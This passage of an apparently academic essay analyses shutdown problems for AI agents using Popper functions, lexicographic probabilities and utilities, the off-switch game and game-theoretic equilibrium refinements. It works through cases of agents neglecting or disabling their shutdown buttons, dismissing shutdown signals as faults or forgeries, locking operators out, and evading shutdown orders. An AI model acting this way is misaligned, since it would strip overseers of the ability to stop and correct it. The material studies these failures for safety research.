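If time 1 passes and the agent is still running, it conditionalizes on "not time 1". Its credence in time 1 drops from 1 to 0, while its credence in time 2 rises from 0 to 0.7 and in time 3 from 0 to 0.3. It writes the notes. If time 2 also passes, its credence in time 3 becomes 1. If it is still running after time 3, it has no possibilities left and its condition is a contradiction. An entry for "later or never" would prevent this. That entry would need either some of the credence now divided between times 2 and 3 or its own fallback. A lexicographic probability system can arrange such fallbacks in ranked layers.

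### Which zero credences can rise

With a Popper function, only evidence that had probability zero can raise a credence from zero. If the evidence E had a probability above zero, the ratio formula still applies, so conditionalizing on E leaves every credence of 0 at 0. If P(E) was 0, the multiplication rule reduces to 0 = 0 × P(Z given E) for any possibility Z with a credence of 0. Any value of P(Z given E) satisfies this, so Z can become probable. In the example, the passing of time 1 raises a credence from zero because the agent had been certain it would not still be running.

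Thornley argues that an agent with a credence of 0 in a trajectory-length would never take that length seriously again, even if God's booming voice announced it. But if the agent has a Popper function, it is guaranteed to keep dismissing that length only if it had given a positive probability to hearing the voice.

This limit is serious for shutdown orders, because an agent directly observes only a signal, not the button press itself. An agent may be certain that nobody will press its button, yet give a small probability to a faulty sensor sending the same signal. When it receives the signal, it will conclude that the sensor is faulty, like the agent that took every shutdown notice for a drill or a prank. Its credence in a press is still 0, so it never uses its credences about what its operators want given a press, however good those are.

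A Popper function helps in such a case only if the agent had given zero probability to every other explanation of the signal. A digitally signed order comes closer to meeting this condition than a voltage on a wire, but an agent that had given even a one-in-a-billion probability to receiving a forged order will conclude that the order is forged. Even the passing of time 1 can fail as evidence, because an agent that had allowed for a fast clock might read 12:01 and conclude only that noon had not yet come.

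Designers could avoid this problem by having the agent stop whenever it receives the signal, whether or not it believes that anyone pressed the button. This doesn't require a Popper function, but the agent would also stop when the signal is forged or caused by a fault.

### Shutdown at an exact instant

If time is continuous, an agent that treats all instants alike gives each one a credence of 0, so it can receive evidence that had probability zero without having been wrong about anything. A natural way to condition on an instant is to condition on a short interval around it and take the limit as the interval shrinks.

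Different ways of shrinking can give different answers, a problem known as the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox. Hájek points out that strips closing in on the equator can give the western hemisphere a probability above 1/2 if the strips are wider in the west.

Something similar can happen with shutdown. Suppose that shutdown occurs and a backup finishes at independent times, each equally likely to be any instant in the same hour. The agent learns that the two times were exactly the same. How likely is it that they fell in the second half-hour?

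- If the agent starts from "within a second of each other" and shrinks the second towards zero, the answer approaches 0.5.
- If it starts from "the shutdown time was within 1% of the backup time", with both measured from the start of the hour, and shrinks the percentage, the answer approaches 0.75. This is because 1% of fifty minutes is a wider window than 1% of ten minutes.

Easwaran discusses one response, which is to make conditional probability also depend on the set of alternatives that the evidence was chosen from. A device that reports the difference between two times has a different set of alternatives from one that reports their ratio. Easwaran suggests that the relevant alternatives are usually clear in real applications. A Popper function has no argument for this set, so its designer would have to settle on one answer. The problem disappears with a digital clock, because two events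 can fall on the same tick with positive probability, and the ratio formula then gives 0.5.

### Choosing the conditional beliefs

*Popper Functions, Lexicographical Probability, and Non-Archimedean Probability* (2016) notes that Popper functions exist for all sets of possibilities, finite or infinite. For many infinite sets, however, nobody can write down a function that covers every possible condition, because the proofs that one exists rely on the axiom of choice. If the list of shutdown times is finite, the function can be written as a table.

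Deciding which conditional beliefs are reasonable is the hard part, and the axioms barely help. Pruss (2015), in *Mixing and matching conditional probabilities*, shows that using one Popper function for conditions with positive probability and any other for conditions with probability zero gives another Popper function. An agent's ordinary beliefs therefore don't restrict what it believes given something it considers impossible.

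For example, a second agent might also be certain of shutdown at time 1 but, if it is still running after time 1, have a credence of 0.01 in shutdown at time 2 and 0.99 in shutdown at time 3. The job then has an expected utility of 9.9, so this agent starts the job instead of writing the notes. The two agents have the same ordinary credences until time 1 passes, and both satisfy every axiom.

The choice can affect safety as well as planning. Suppose two agents are certain that nobody will press their shutdown buttons. One believes that, given a press, its operators have found a serious fault, while the other believes that, given a press, an intruder has taken over the control room. Even if both want to do what their operators would want, the first has a reason to stop and the second to resist.

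A designer could try to narrow the choice by requiring the agent to treat similar possibilities alike, but this may not always work. Pruss (2015), in *Popper Functions, Uniform Distributions and Infinite Sequences of Heads*, argues that Popper functions often fail to do what philosophers wanted from them under plausible symmetry conditions. Equal treatment is possible on a finite list, since the agent could have a credence of 0.5 in each of times 2 and 3, but it isn't always sensible. If shutdowns usually fail to happen on time because an operator is running late, time 2 should be more probable than time 3.

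Training gives little evidence about these beliefs either. If every training run ends at time 1, the agent that would write the notes and the agent that would start the job earn the same rewards, so training favours neither. Training gives almost as little evidence about beliefs conditional on very rare events. If one run in a million continues past time 1, there is about a 99% chance that none of 10,000 runs will.

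Designers could deliberately let the agent run past its expected shutdown and reward it for good conduct. But an agent that learns from how often things happen would then stop being certain that shutdown comes at time 1, so ordinary conditional probabilities would be enough.

Popper functions therefore suit agents whose designers can write conditional beliefs into an explicit model. Holtman's simulated factory is a possible example. Holtman replaced each undefined expected utility with 0. A Popper function could instead have supplied a different value for each action, based on how production would continue if the button were not pressed. Holtman did not try this, and someone would still have had to specify how production would continue.

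## Lexicographic probabilities: ranked layers of belief

An agent with a Popper function has beliefs about what would follow a button press, even if it considers the press impossible. Until the press happens, though, those beliefs don't affect its choices, because it weighs the outcomes of each act by its ordinary credences, and its credence in a press is 0. A lexicographic probability system lets the agent act on such beliefs in advance, but only to break ties. The name comes from dictionaries, which order words by their first letters and use the second letters only when the first are the same.

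### The decision rule

Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991), in *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty*, define a lexicographic probability system as a finite list of probability distributions over the same possibilities. Each distribution is a layer of belief, and the agent has one utility function for all of them. To compare two acts, the agent calculates their expected utilities under the first distribution and picks the act with the higher one. It uses each later distribution only if the expected utilities are exactly equal under all the earlier ones.

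Their example is a gambler betting on a die. In her first layer, each of the six faces has a probability of 1/6. In her second, the die lands on one of its twelve edges, each with a probability of 1/12. She can choose a bet that pays $1 if the die lands on face 2 or any edge, or a bet that pays some prize if it lands on face 1. If the prize for face 1 is also $1, the bets tie in the first layer, and she chooses the bet on face 2 because it also pays in the second. If the prize for face 1 is $1.01, she bets on face 1 because that bet is better in the first layer, and the second layer only breaks ties. No prize for face 1 would make her indifferent between the two bets. She ignores the die's corners because they have probability zero in both layers.

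Blume and colleagues wanted to fix two faults in standard expected utility theory. The theory gives an agent no probabilities conditional on events with probability zero, and it allows the agent to choose an act that is never better than some alternative and is sometimes worse. Regularity would fix both faults, but they consider it too restrictive because game theorists often need to describe players who are certain what their opponents will do. They prove that an agent with layered beliefs avoids the second fault if every possibility has a positive probability in at least one layer.

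They weaken the Archimedean axiom to allow this behaviour. If an agent prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z*, the axiom requires a gamble between *x* and *z* to be better than *y* when the chance of *x* is close enough to 1, and worse than *y* when it is close enough to 0. No outcome can then be so bad that even the smallest chance of it ruins a gamble. The weaker axiom applies this requirement only when the agent compares what acts would yield in a single possibility. The gambler can therefore make ordinary trade-offs between prizes for face 1, but she never gives up anything on the faces for a gain on the edges.

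### Maintaining the shutdown button

Blume and colleagues were not writing about shutdown, so the button examples below apply their rule to a problem they did not consider. Suppose a factory robot can either maintain its shutdown button or neglect it. Maintenance uses up *c* units of production. The designers have made the robot care about stopping properly, which gives it these utilities:

| | Nobody ever presses the button | Somebody presses it |
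|---|---|---|
| Maintain the button | 10 − *c* | 8 |
| Neglect the button | 10 | 0 |

In the robot's first layer of belief, nobody ever presses the button, and in its second, somebody does. If maintaining the button doesn't reduce utility, maintaining it and not maintaining it both have an expected utility of 10 in the first layer. The second layer breaks the tie. There, maintaining the button has an expected utility of 8 and not maintaining it has 0, so the robot maintains it.

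If *c* is even slightly above 0, neglecting the button has the higher expected utility in the first layer, so the robot never consults the second, however much is at stake there. It wouldn't give up 0.01 units to maintain the button even if a press on a neglected button had a utility of minus one billion instead of 0.

The robot's preferences violate the Archimedean axiom. It prefers maintenance that uses no units to neglect, and neglect to maintenance that uses 0.01 units. Under the axiom, it must then rank some gamble between the two kinds of maintenance above neglect. But even a gamble with a 0.999999 chance of using no units has a first-layer utility of 9.99999999, which is less than the 10 for neglect.

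An ordinary maximizer with a credence of *p* in a press maintains the button if

(1 − *p*)(10 − *c*) + 8*p* > 10(1 − *p*),

which simplifies to 8*p* > (1 − *p*)*c*. If *p* and *c* are both 0.01, the left side is 0.08 and the right side is 0.0099, so the agent maintains the button.

| Production used by maintenance | Certain of no press, one layer | Certain of no press, press in second layer | Credence of 0.01 in a press |
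|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Either | Maintains | Maintains |
| 0.01 | Neglects | Neglects | Maintains |
| 0.08 | Neglects | Neglects | Maintains |
| 0.1 | Neglects | Neglects | Neglects |

A second layer therefore secures only precautions that use no resources, and almost every precaution uses some. Inspecting a wire takes time and electricity, and even remembering to inspect it takes memory. An exact tie in the first layer is also unlikely when the robot has to estimate its utilities, because a rounding error in the tenth decimal place is enough to break it.

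Designers might tell the robot to treat utilities within, say, 0.05 of each other as tied, but that can make its preferences circular. Suppose the utilities in the first and second layers are 10 and 0 for no maintenance, 9.96 and 4 for light maintenance, and 9.92 and 8 for full maintenance. The robot prefers light maintenance to none, because they tie in the first layer and light maintenance is better in the second. It prefers full maintenance to light for the same reason. But it prefers no maintenance to full, because their first-layer utilities differ by more than 0.05.

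The robot could avoid the circle by first listing every option within 0.05 of the best and then using the second layer to choose from that list. It would then do light maintenance. But 0.05 would be the most it would give up for precautions, whether neglect would ruin a batch of parts or kill someone. An agent with a positive credence in a press gives up more production when more is at stake.

Layers help only if the agent's goals already favour stopping, and breaking ties can otherwise make an agent more dangerous. When the ordinary maximizer with 1,000 units at stake had a credence of 0 that the button would be pressed, it was indifferent between planning to comply and planning to resist. A second layer in which somebody presses the button breaks that tie in favour of resisting. The agent would also choose between two equally productive floor plans by picking the one that happened to put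 a heavy machine in front of the button.

### Beliefs after a surprise

When the agent learns that an event has occurred, it drops every layer that gave the event probability zero and conditionalizes the rest as usual. After a button press, the factory robot drops its first layer, and its second becomes its first. It is now certain of the press and wants to stop properly, but it may no longer be able to do so if it has neglected the button for a year.

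Hammond (1992), in *Elementary Non-Archimedean Representations of Probability for Decision Theory and Games*, describes a case in which planning late does no harm. An agent will receive a payoff of 1 with probability 1, and will reach a choice between payoffs of 2 and 0 with probability 0. Planning to take the 2 has the same expected payoff as planning to take the 0, so expected utility permits either plan, even though taking the 0 would be foolish. A lone agent could avoid this problem by leaving the zero-probability choice out of its plan and deciding only if it got there.

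Hammond rejects this solution for games, where a player has to predict how others would respond to a move that nobody expects. It also fails for the shutdown button, even with only one agent, because maintenance has to happen before the button is pressed.

Layers can also provide a series of fallbacks. The agent that was certain of shutdown at time 1 had a credence of 0.7 in time 2 and 0.3 in time 3 if time 1 passed, but nothing to believe if it was still running after time 3. A third layer fills the gap:

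| Layer | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If time 1 passes, the agent drops the first layer. If time 2 passes as well, the second layer gives time 3 a credence of 1. If time 3 passes too, only the third layer is left. Halpern compares such an agent to someone who has a ranked list of hypotheses about how the world works and who discards a hypothesis only after seeing something it ruled out.

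The layers also affect this agent's plans before time 1. The second layer breaks the tie between writing handover notes and starting a long job by 4 to 3, so the agent prefers the notes from the start.

When a signal is ambiguous, layers help no more than a Popper function does. If the first layer allows for a faulty sensor but not for a real press, the agent keeps that layer after the signal, because a fault could explain it. The possibility of a real press stays in the second layer, so the agent stops only if, by the first layer's probabilities, stopping is no worse than carrying on.

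### How layers relate to Popper functions and infinitesimals

Layered beliefs, Popper functions and infinitesimal probabilities are closely related. Halpern proves that, for a finite set of possibilities, layers and infinitesimals always lead to the same choices. Two layers can be converted into a single distribution by giving the first a weight of 1 − *ε* and the second a weight of *ε*, where *ε* is a positive infinitesimal. A third layer gets a weight of *ε*², which is infinitely smaller than *ε*.

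The conversion shows why the factory robot neglects its button. An ordinary maximizer maintains the button only if its credence in a press is above *c* / (8 + *c*). That threshold is about 0.00125 if maintenance uses 0.01 units, and about 0.000000125 if it uses a millionth of a unit. An infinitesimal credence is below the threshold for any loss that is a positive real number. A designer who satisfied regularity by giving a press an infinitesimal credence would therefore get an agent that neglects its button just as readily.

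Popper functions match a narrower class of layered systems, in which no possibility has a positive probability in more than one layer. Applying the ratio formula in the first layer where B has a positive probability gives the probability of A given B. In the other direction, the first layer consists of the possibilities to which the agent gives a positive credence, the second consists of those that become probable on the supposition that none of the first is true, and so on. Halpern proves that on a finite set each Popper function corresponds to exactly one such system. Game theorists often call these functions conditional probability systems, and Hammond also shows that they are equivalent to layers without overlap.

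Overlapping layers can express preferences that no Popper function can represent. Suppose an agent's first layer makes two operators, Ana and Ben, equally likely to be on duty, and its second layer, which breaks ties, makes Ana certain to be on duty. Offered $1 for a correct guess, the agent names Ana. If the prize for correctly naming Ben rises to $1.01, it names Ben. Halpern uses a case with this structure to prove the point. A Popper function gives both operators a probability of 0.5, so it cannot record that the agent favors Ana when the prizes are equal.

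Equivalent beliefs don't guarantee the same behaviour, either, so designers have to specify the decision rule as well as the beliefs. An agent can have the beliefs in the factory robot's two layers and still choose by unconditional expected utility, as the agent with the Popper function did, which would make it indifferent to free maintenance. The game theorist Roger Myerson built a theory of preferences on conditional probability systems, but Blume and colleagues point out that his theory doesn't rule out acts like neglecting a button that the agent could maintain for free.

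Unlike layers, infinitesimals can also record whether the agent considers two events independent. Suppose a press and a broken wire each have a probability of *ε*. If they are independent, the probability of both is *ε*². Changing this to *ε*³ would mean they were no longer independent, but the order of the layers and every choice would stay the same. Hammond argues for infinitesimals on related grounds, since they let an agent multiply the probabilities of independent events to get the probability that all of them happen.

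With infinitely many possibilities, the match is less complete. An agent can give every whole number the same infinitesimal probability, but no list of ordinary distributions treats all the whole numbers alike. Wolfgang Spohn proved that Popper functions still match a suitable class of layered systems if probabilities must add up correctly over infinite lists. Halpern shows that even then, some infinitesimal probabilities have no layered equivalent. In *Triangulating Non-Archimedean Probability*, Brickhill and Horsten (2018) find that all three approaches are "in a good sense interchangeable" for a specific kind of infinitesimal probability. An agent with a finite list of shutdown times avoids these complications.

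### Ranking goals instead of beliefs

Lexicographic utility, which is easy to confuse with lexicographic probability, ranks an agent's goals rather than its beliefs. The agent has ordinary credences and picks the act with the best expected result for its most important goal, considering the next goal only to break an exact tie. Designers could use this to rank obeying shutdown orders above every other goal.

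Suppose the factory robot's first goal is to minimize the chance of disobeying a shutdown order, and its second is production. It has a credence of 0.01 that the button will be pressed, and it would certainly fail to stop if it had neglected the button. Maintaining the button therefore reduces the chance of disobedience from 0.01 to zero, so the robot does it even if that uses up all 10 units of production. It would do the same with a credence of one in a billion. When the robot's beliefs were layered instead of its goals, it gave up no production to maintain the button.

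Layered goals don't help, though, at a credence of exactly 0. The chance of disobedience is then 0 whatever the robot does, so its options tie on obedience and it chooses the one that produces the most. It therefore neglects the button if maintaining it would reduce production at all.

A designer could combine the two methods, but the result depends on the order of comparison. If the robot compares both goals in its first layer of belief before looking at the second, it still chooses based on production and neglects the button. If it compares the chance of disobedience in every layer before considering production, it maintains the button however much production it loses, even though it is certain that nobody will press it.

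That robot would be safe in one respect but probably useless, because almost anything it does could affect whether it obeys a future order. Moving a box might have a one-in-a-trillion chance of damaging the wire, while standing still and inspecting the wire might make damage slightly less likely, so the robot would keep inspecting. Production would count only if two acts had exactly the same effect on obedience, and an agent that rules out no possibility would rarely find two such acts. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* gives shutdown instructions this kind of priority. It acknowledges that a strict rule against killing might stop a robot from driving at all, but considers shutdown more tractable because the instruction is clear.

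A poorly chosen first goal could also make the robot prevent shutdown orders. Its chance of disobeying an order is the chance that it receives one multiplied by the chance that it then fails to stop. If its first goal is to minimize that product and it can't reduce the chance of failure to zero, it can still make orders less likely by locking its operators out of the control room, and no loss of production would outweigh the reduction. Rewarding it for each order it obeyed would instead give it a reason to provoke orders.

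One way to avoid both problems is to score the agent's own conduct instead of its effects on the world. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) does this for an agent that can wait for a person's approval, switch itself off, or disable its off switch and act at once. The agent scores 1 for deference if it waits and −1 otherwise. Since it can always wait, it can get the full deference score and still care about its other goals, which are, in order of priority, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding side effects that close off future options, and doing its task.

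Nayebi calls this ranking lexicographic, but the agent actually maximizes a weighted sum of the five scores. The weights are finite, and they work because the scores are bounded. Acting without waiting lowers the deference score by 2. The most the agent could gain in return is 2 on truthfulness, 1 on side effects and 2*B* on the task, where the task score lies between −*B* and *B*. The weight on deference must therefore satisfy

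weight on deference > weight on truthfulness + ½ × weight on side effects + *B* × weight on the task.

For example, if *B* is 10 and the weights on truthfulness, side effects and the task are 22, 21 and 1, a weight of 43 on deference is enough. If *B* were 100, the weight would have to be above 132.5. A true lexicographic ranking would need no such bound. Nayebi proves that, under this condition and two similar ones, the agent always waits in a game with a single decision. Nayebi also proves a limit on how often the agent can fail if it has learned the scores imperfectly.

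Finite weights allow trade-offs that a strict ranking forbids. Suppose keeping the off switch working has a weight of 30. A fall of 0.001 in the chance that it works then lowers the total by 0.03, which a task gain of 0.04 outweighs. Under a strict ranking, no task gain could outweigh that fall. The weighted sum protects the off switch less, but it lets the agent accept tiny risks and so get some work done.

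With a weighted sum, the amount the agent will give up for a precaution again depends on its credence. Suppose stopping properly has a weight of 1,000 relative to production. If the factory robot has a credence of 0.01 that its button will be pressed, it will give up about 10 units to keep the button working. At a credence of one in a million it will give up about 0.001 units, and at a credence of 0 it will give up nothing.

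## Equilibrium refinements: planning for a button press that is not expected

The factory robot looked after its shutdown button only if its designers had already made it value stopping. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that can have a reason to accept a press without that value. Its goal is to do what its user wants, but it is unsure what that is, so when the user switches it off, it learns that its plan was bad. A robot that is certain its plan is good has nothing to learn from a press, and it may also have no sensible plan for responding to one. Game theorists have several tests, called equilibrium refinements, for whether a plan for an unexpected event is sensible.

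### The off-switch game

A robot and a human play the game, and the robot moves first. It can act immediately, bypassing the off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth *U* to the human, who knows *U*. The robot has only a probability distribution over *U*, but it tries to maximize value for the human.

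A rational human approves the action if *U* is at least 0 and presses the switch otherwise, so waiting is worth the larger of *U* and 0. If the robot decides by itself, it gets the larger of E[*U*] and 0. Its gain from waiting is therefore

E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0).

Suppose *U* is 4 with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 5 = 0.4. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 0 = 2.4, a gain of 2.0, because the human stops the action whenever it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, the gain is never negative, and is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad.

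If the robot is certain that *U* is 4, acting and waiting are both worth 4, so waiting gains it 0. It is also certain that a rational human will approve, so it assigns probability zero to a button press. A robot that keeps learning about its user moves towards this certainty. The alignment website Arbital calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

Human error makes matters worse for a confident robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler a big red off switch. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with some fixed probability, whether the action is good or bad. With the same two possible values of *U*, the robot waits only if the error rate is low enough:

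| Robot's credence that *U* is 4 | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Error rate above which it acts at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 45% |
| 0.9 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 12% |
| 0.99 | 3.91 | 3.96 | 1.2% |
| 0.999 | 3.991 | 3.996 | 0.12% |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². Its gain from waiting is

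*σ*² × *r* − |*μ*| × *c*,

where *r* is the average rate at which the human's chance of approving rises with *U*, and *c* is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random. The first is what it gains because the human's choices depend on *U*, and it shrinks to nothing as the robot becomes certain.

Making the robot as unsure as possible doesn't solve the problem. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, robots that were less certain than their evidence justified were more willing to wait for the human but did less for their users, and the loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from. In their model, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, consult them and then decide for itself.

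### Objections to the off-switch game

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) gives an example in which a small chance of a misleading answer makes it better for a robot not to ask. The robot, Rob, is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice, and thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking a perfectly reliable Alice is worth 40.5. If Alice's answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better to book without asking. Her answer could mislead him because he mishears her, or because she lies or deceives herself about what she wants. For any error rate above zero, a robot that is confident enough that its action is good does better not to ask.

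One reply is that Rob is right not to ask. At an error rate of 2%, a refusal from Alice has about a 16% chance of being a mistake, and wrongly giving up the hotel would lose her far more on average (45) than wrongly booking it (5). Neth answers that this sounds reasonable only if Rob's starting beliefs are reasonable. The off-switch game was attractive because the robot would always defer, so designers wouldn't need to specify people's values correctly. If deference depends on the robot's starting beliefs, designers have to get those right instead, which may be just as hard.

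Neth also distinguishes deferring from learning. With an error rate of 2%, deferring to Alice is worth about 39.7, but Rob can still get 40 by listening to her answer and booking anyway. Extra information never makes Rob worse off here, as long as Rob can ignore it. A robot could therefore choose to listen to its user and still disobey.

Some robots might even prefer not to receive free information. I. J. Good's 1967 proof that free information never hurts assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will update by conditionalization. An agent that gives special weight to the worst case may avoid evidence because it could be misleading. An agent that thinks its own updating might go wrong can also have reason to refuse information, and Neth expects advanced agents to have such doubts, since they are physical systems that can malfunction.

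Wängberg and colleagues allow the human to make the two kinds of mistake at different rates. In the example where *U* is 4 or −5, let *x* be the chance that the human stops a good action and *y* the chance that the human lets a bad one through. Waiting is better than acting at once if

2.4*x* + 2*y* < 2.

The robot will wait for a human who misses almost every bad action, as long as that human never stops a good one, because the robot would have taken all of those bad actions itself. Stopping good actions makes waiting less worthwhile. If the human stops more than five in six of them, waiting is not worth it, even if the human also catches every bad action.

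Wängberg and colleagues model a human who makes a mistake as a rational player with the opposite goals, so that the human stays rational in the game-theoretic sense. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* calls this unrealistic and instead adds random noise to the human's judgement, but reaches a similar conclusion that a robot with no uncertainty never does best by deferring to a human who might err. If asking uses any resources, such a robot won't defer even to a perfect human. In 1,000 simulations, a robot that learned a single best estimate of its user's preferences never deferred, while robots that kept even an approximate measure of their uncertainty sometimes did. The paper uses these results to answer the worry that exact updating is too hard to compute, but acknowledges that how an agent should update over time is still an open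 problem.

A robot can also be uncertain about the wrong things. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* shows that a programming error can make a robot ignore orders in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game. In one example, a risky plan is worth 2 or −50, depending on what the user wants, and a safe plan is worth 1. One robot in ten has a sign error and believes that the risky plan is worth 2 or 54. It takes the risky plan whatever the user orders, because even 2 is more than the safe plan's 1. Half the time the result is −50, which lowers the average over all robots by 2.5, more than the other cases add.

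A robot with the same error does less harm if its programmers hard-code it to obey a shutdown order. The user can then order the safe plan first and a shutdown second. Working robots earn 1. Faulty robots ignore the first order but obey the second, so they earn 0, and the average is 0.9. This protection doesn't depend on what the robot believes about its user.

The human may also know less than the robot. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that when the two have different information, telling the human more can make the robot defer less often. So the case for deference is strongest when the robot is uncertain and the human is reliable and well informed, and weakest when the robot is certain.

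### Plans for a press that never comes

An agent that is certain nobody will press its button has the same expected utility whatever it plans to do after a press. A Nash equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only their own plan. An equilibrium in which nobody presses the button can therefore include a foolish plan for what the agent would do after a press.

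Imagine a factory where everything is running well. If the operator leaves the emergency switch alone, the operator and the agent each get 10. If the operator throws it, the doors unlock and people can walk onto the factory floor. The agent then gets 0 if it stops and −10 if it carries on, because its designers have made it care about injuries. The operator gets 4 if it stops and 1 if it carries on, so the operator has no wish to throw the switch. (The game theorists who invented the refinements weren't writing about shutdown, and this factory is an invented test of their ideas.)

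In one Nash equilibrium, the operator leaves the switch alone and the agent plans to stop if it is thrown. In another, the operator also leaves it alone, but the agent plans to carry on. The agent gets 10 in both. But if the operator did throw the switch, carrying on would be worse than stopping by the agent's own standards.

Reinhard Selten proposed a remedy in 1965. A subgame starts at a point where the player about to move knows exactly what has happened so far, and it includes everything that could follow. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if the players' plans are also a Nash equilibrium within every subgame, including subgames the players never reach. Throwing the switch starts a subgame in which the agent gets 0 if it stops and −10 if it carries on, so the only subgame-perfect plan is to stop.

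Selten later decided that this did not deal with every problem in the unreached parts of a game. *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (Selten, 1975) introduced a stricter test, now called trembling-hand perfection. In this test, players occasionally make moves they didn't intend, as if their hands shook. Every possible move then has at least a small probability, so every part of the game can be reached. An equilibrium passes if the trembles can be shrunk towards zero in at least one way that keeps each player's plan a best reply to the others' trembling plans throughout.

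If the operator throws the switch by mistake with probability *ε*, the agent's plans are worth

Stop: 10(1 − *ε*) + 0 × *ε*

Carry on: 10(1 − *ε*) − 10*ε*

Stopping is better by 10*ε*. That is only 0.00001 if *ε* is one in a million, but stopping remains better however small *ε* becomes, so carrying on fails this test too.

Now suppose the designers forgot about injuries, and the agent gets 5 for the goods it produces if it carries on. With the same tremble, carrying on is better by 5*ε*, so the agent plans to disobey.

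| Value to the agent of carrying on (stopping is worth 0) | Plans in a Nash equilibrium | Plans that are subgame perfect or trembling-hand perfect |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | Either | Stop |
| 0 | Either | Either |
| 5 | Either | Carry on |

These refinements require an agent to act on its own values in situations it doesn't expect, but they don't make it obedient. The agent that gets 5 passes both tests but doesn't meet the definition of obedience that Carey and Everitt use, which requires the agent to shut down under an intervention that makes someone ask it to.

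A designer needs the agent to prefer stopping once someone has given the order, whatever it would prefer otherwise. Thorstad illustrates this distinction with a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when told to. Other things being equal, the dog would rather eat it, but it prefers to drop it if its owner objects. A refinement makes an agent plan according to a preference of this kind if the agent already has one, but it can't create the preference.

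### When the agent cannot tell why the signal came

Subgame perfection worked in the factory because the agent knew exactly what the operator had done. Suppose there is also a test switch, which sends the agent the same signal but leaves the doors locked. The agent can't tell which switch the operator has thrown. If the operator leaves both alone, each player still gets 10. Otherwise they get:

| Operator's move | Agent stops | Agent carries on |
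|---|---|---|
| Throws the test switch | Operator 8, agent 0 | Operator 7, agent 5 |
| Throws the emergency switch | Operator 4, agent 0 | Operator 1, agent −10 |

No subgame begins when the signal arrives, because the agent doesn't know which switch the operator threw. Subgame perfection therefore allows it to plan either response, as Nash equilibrium does. To choose sensibly, the agent needs a probability *q* that the signal came from the emergency switch. Carrying on is worth −10*q* + 5(1 − *q*), or 5 − 15*q*, so the agent should stop if *q* is above one third. But the operator isn't expected to throw either switch, so the ratio formula gives 0/0 for *q*.

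David Kreps and Robert Wilson's sequential equilibrium (1982) deals with this by making beliefs part of the equilibrium. It specifies a plan for each player and a belief for every point where a player might have to choose. At each of these points, the player's plan for the rest of the game must be the best one given the belief there. The beliefs must also be consistent, meaning they are the limit of what the ratio formula gives as the players' trembles shrink to zero.

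For example, suppose the operator throws each switch by mistake with probability *ε*. The ratio formula gives *q* = *ε* / (2*ε*) = 1/2 for every *ε* above zero, and so also in the limit. Carrying on is then worth −2.5, and the agent stops. But if the operator throws the test switch by mistake with probability *ε* and the emergency switch with probability *ε*², then *q* is *ε* / (1 + *ε*), which shrinks to 0 as *ε* does. In the limit, the agent expects to get 5 by carrying on.

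Kreps and Wilson's definition and Selten's both allow either set of trembles, so the agent can stop or carry on and pass both tests. Like a Popper function, the limiting beliefs give conditional probabilities where the ratio formula leaves them undefined, but someone still has to choose those probabilities.

The literature on shutdown also leaves this choice open. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* models the off-switch game as a signalling game, in which the human sends the robot a message about their preferences. The robot must have a belief after every possible message, but it has to calculate that belief by Bayes' rule only for messages the human would send in equilibrium. The definition of equilibrium doesn't restrict what the robot believes after any other message.

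Myerson (1978), in *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept*, narrowed the choice by assuming that players make more harmful mistakes much less often than less harmful ones. In a proper equilibrium, a player makes a worse move at most *ε* times as often as a better one, and *ε* then shrinks to zero.

In the factory, throwing the test switch gives the operator a payoff of 7 or 8, and throwing the emergency switch gives a payoff of 1 or 4. Throwing the emergency switch is the worse mistake, so in a proper equilibrium the operator is far less likely to make it. *q* therefore shrinks to 0, and the agent's only plan is to carry on. If throwing the test switch were the worse mistake, perhaps because each test halted production for a week, *q* would approach 1 and the agent would stop.

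The strictest of the four refinements thus gives the most definite answer, and in this factory that answer is the dangerous one. Myerson's assumption is reasonable for accidents, since people are more careful around an emergency switch. But people mostly use emergency switches on purpose, because they have noticed something wrong.

### Whose tremble?

In the standard definitions the players tremble, so an unexpected press is a slip by the operator. The agent learns nothing from it about whether its work is going well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a press that is unrelated to *U* with a lightning strike. If the human switches the robot off at random, the value of waiting is a weighted average of *U* and 0, so waiting can't be better than the robot choosing for itself whether to act or switch off.

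A robot that expects its user to make occasional slips may avoid its off switch. In one version of the example in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, the hard-coded robot can take a route on which no shutdown order can reach it. The robot assumes that its user chooses at random on rare occasions, less than 1% of the time. If it has the sign error, it believes that its plan is excellent and that any shutdown order would be a mistake, so it takes the route that orders can't reach.

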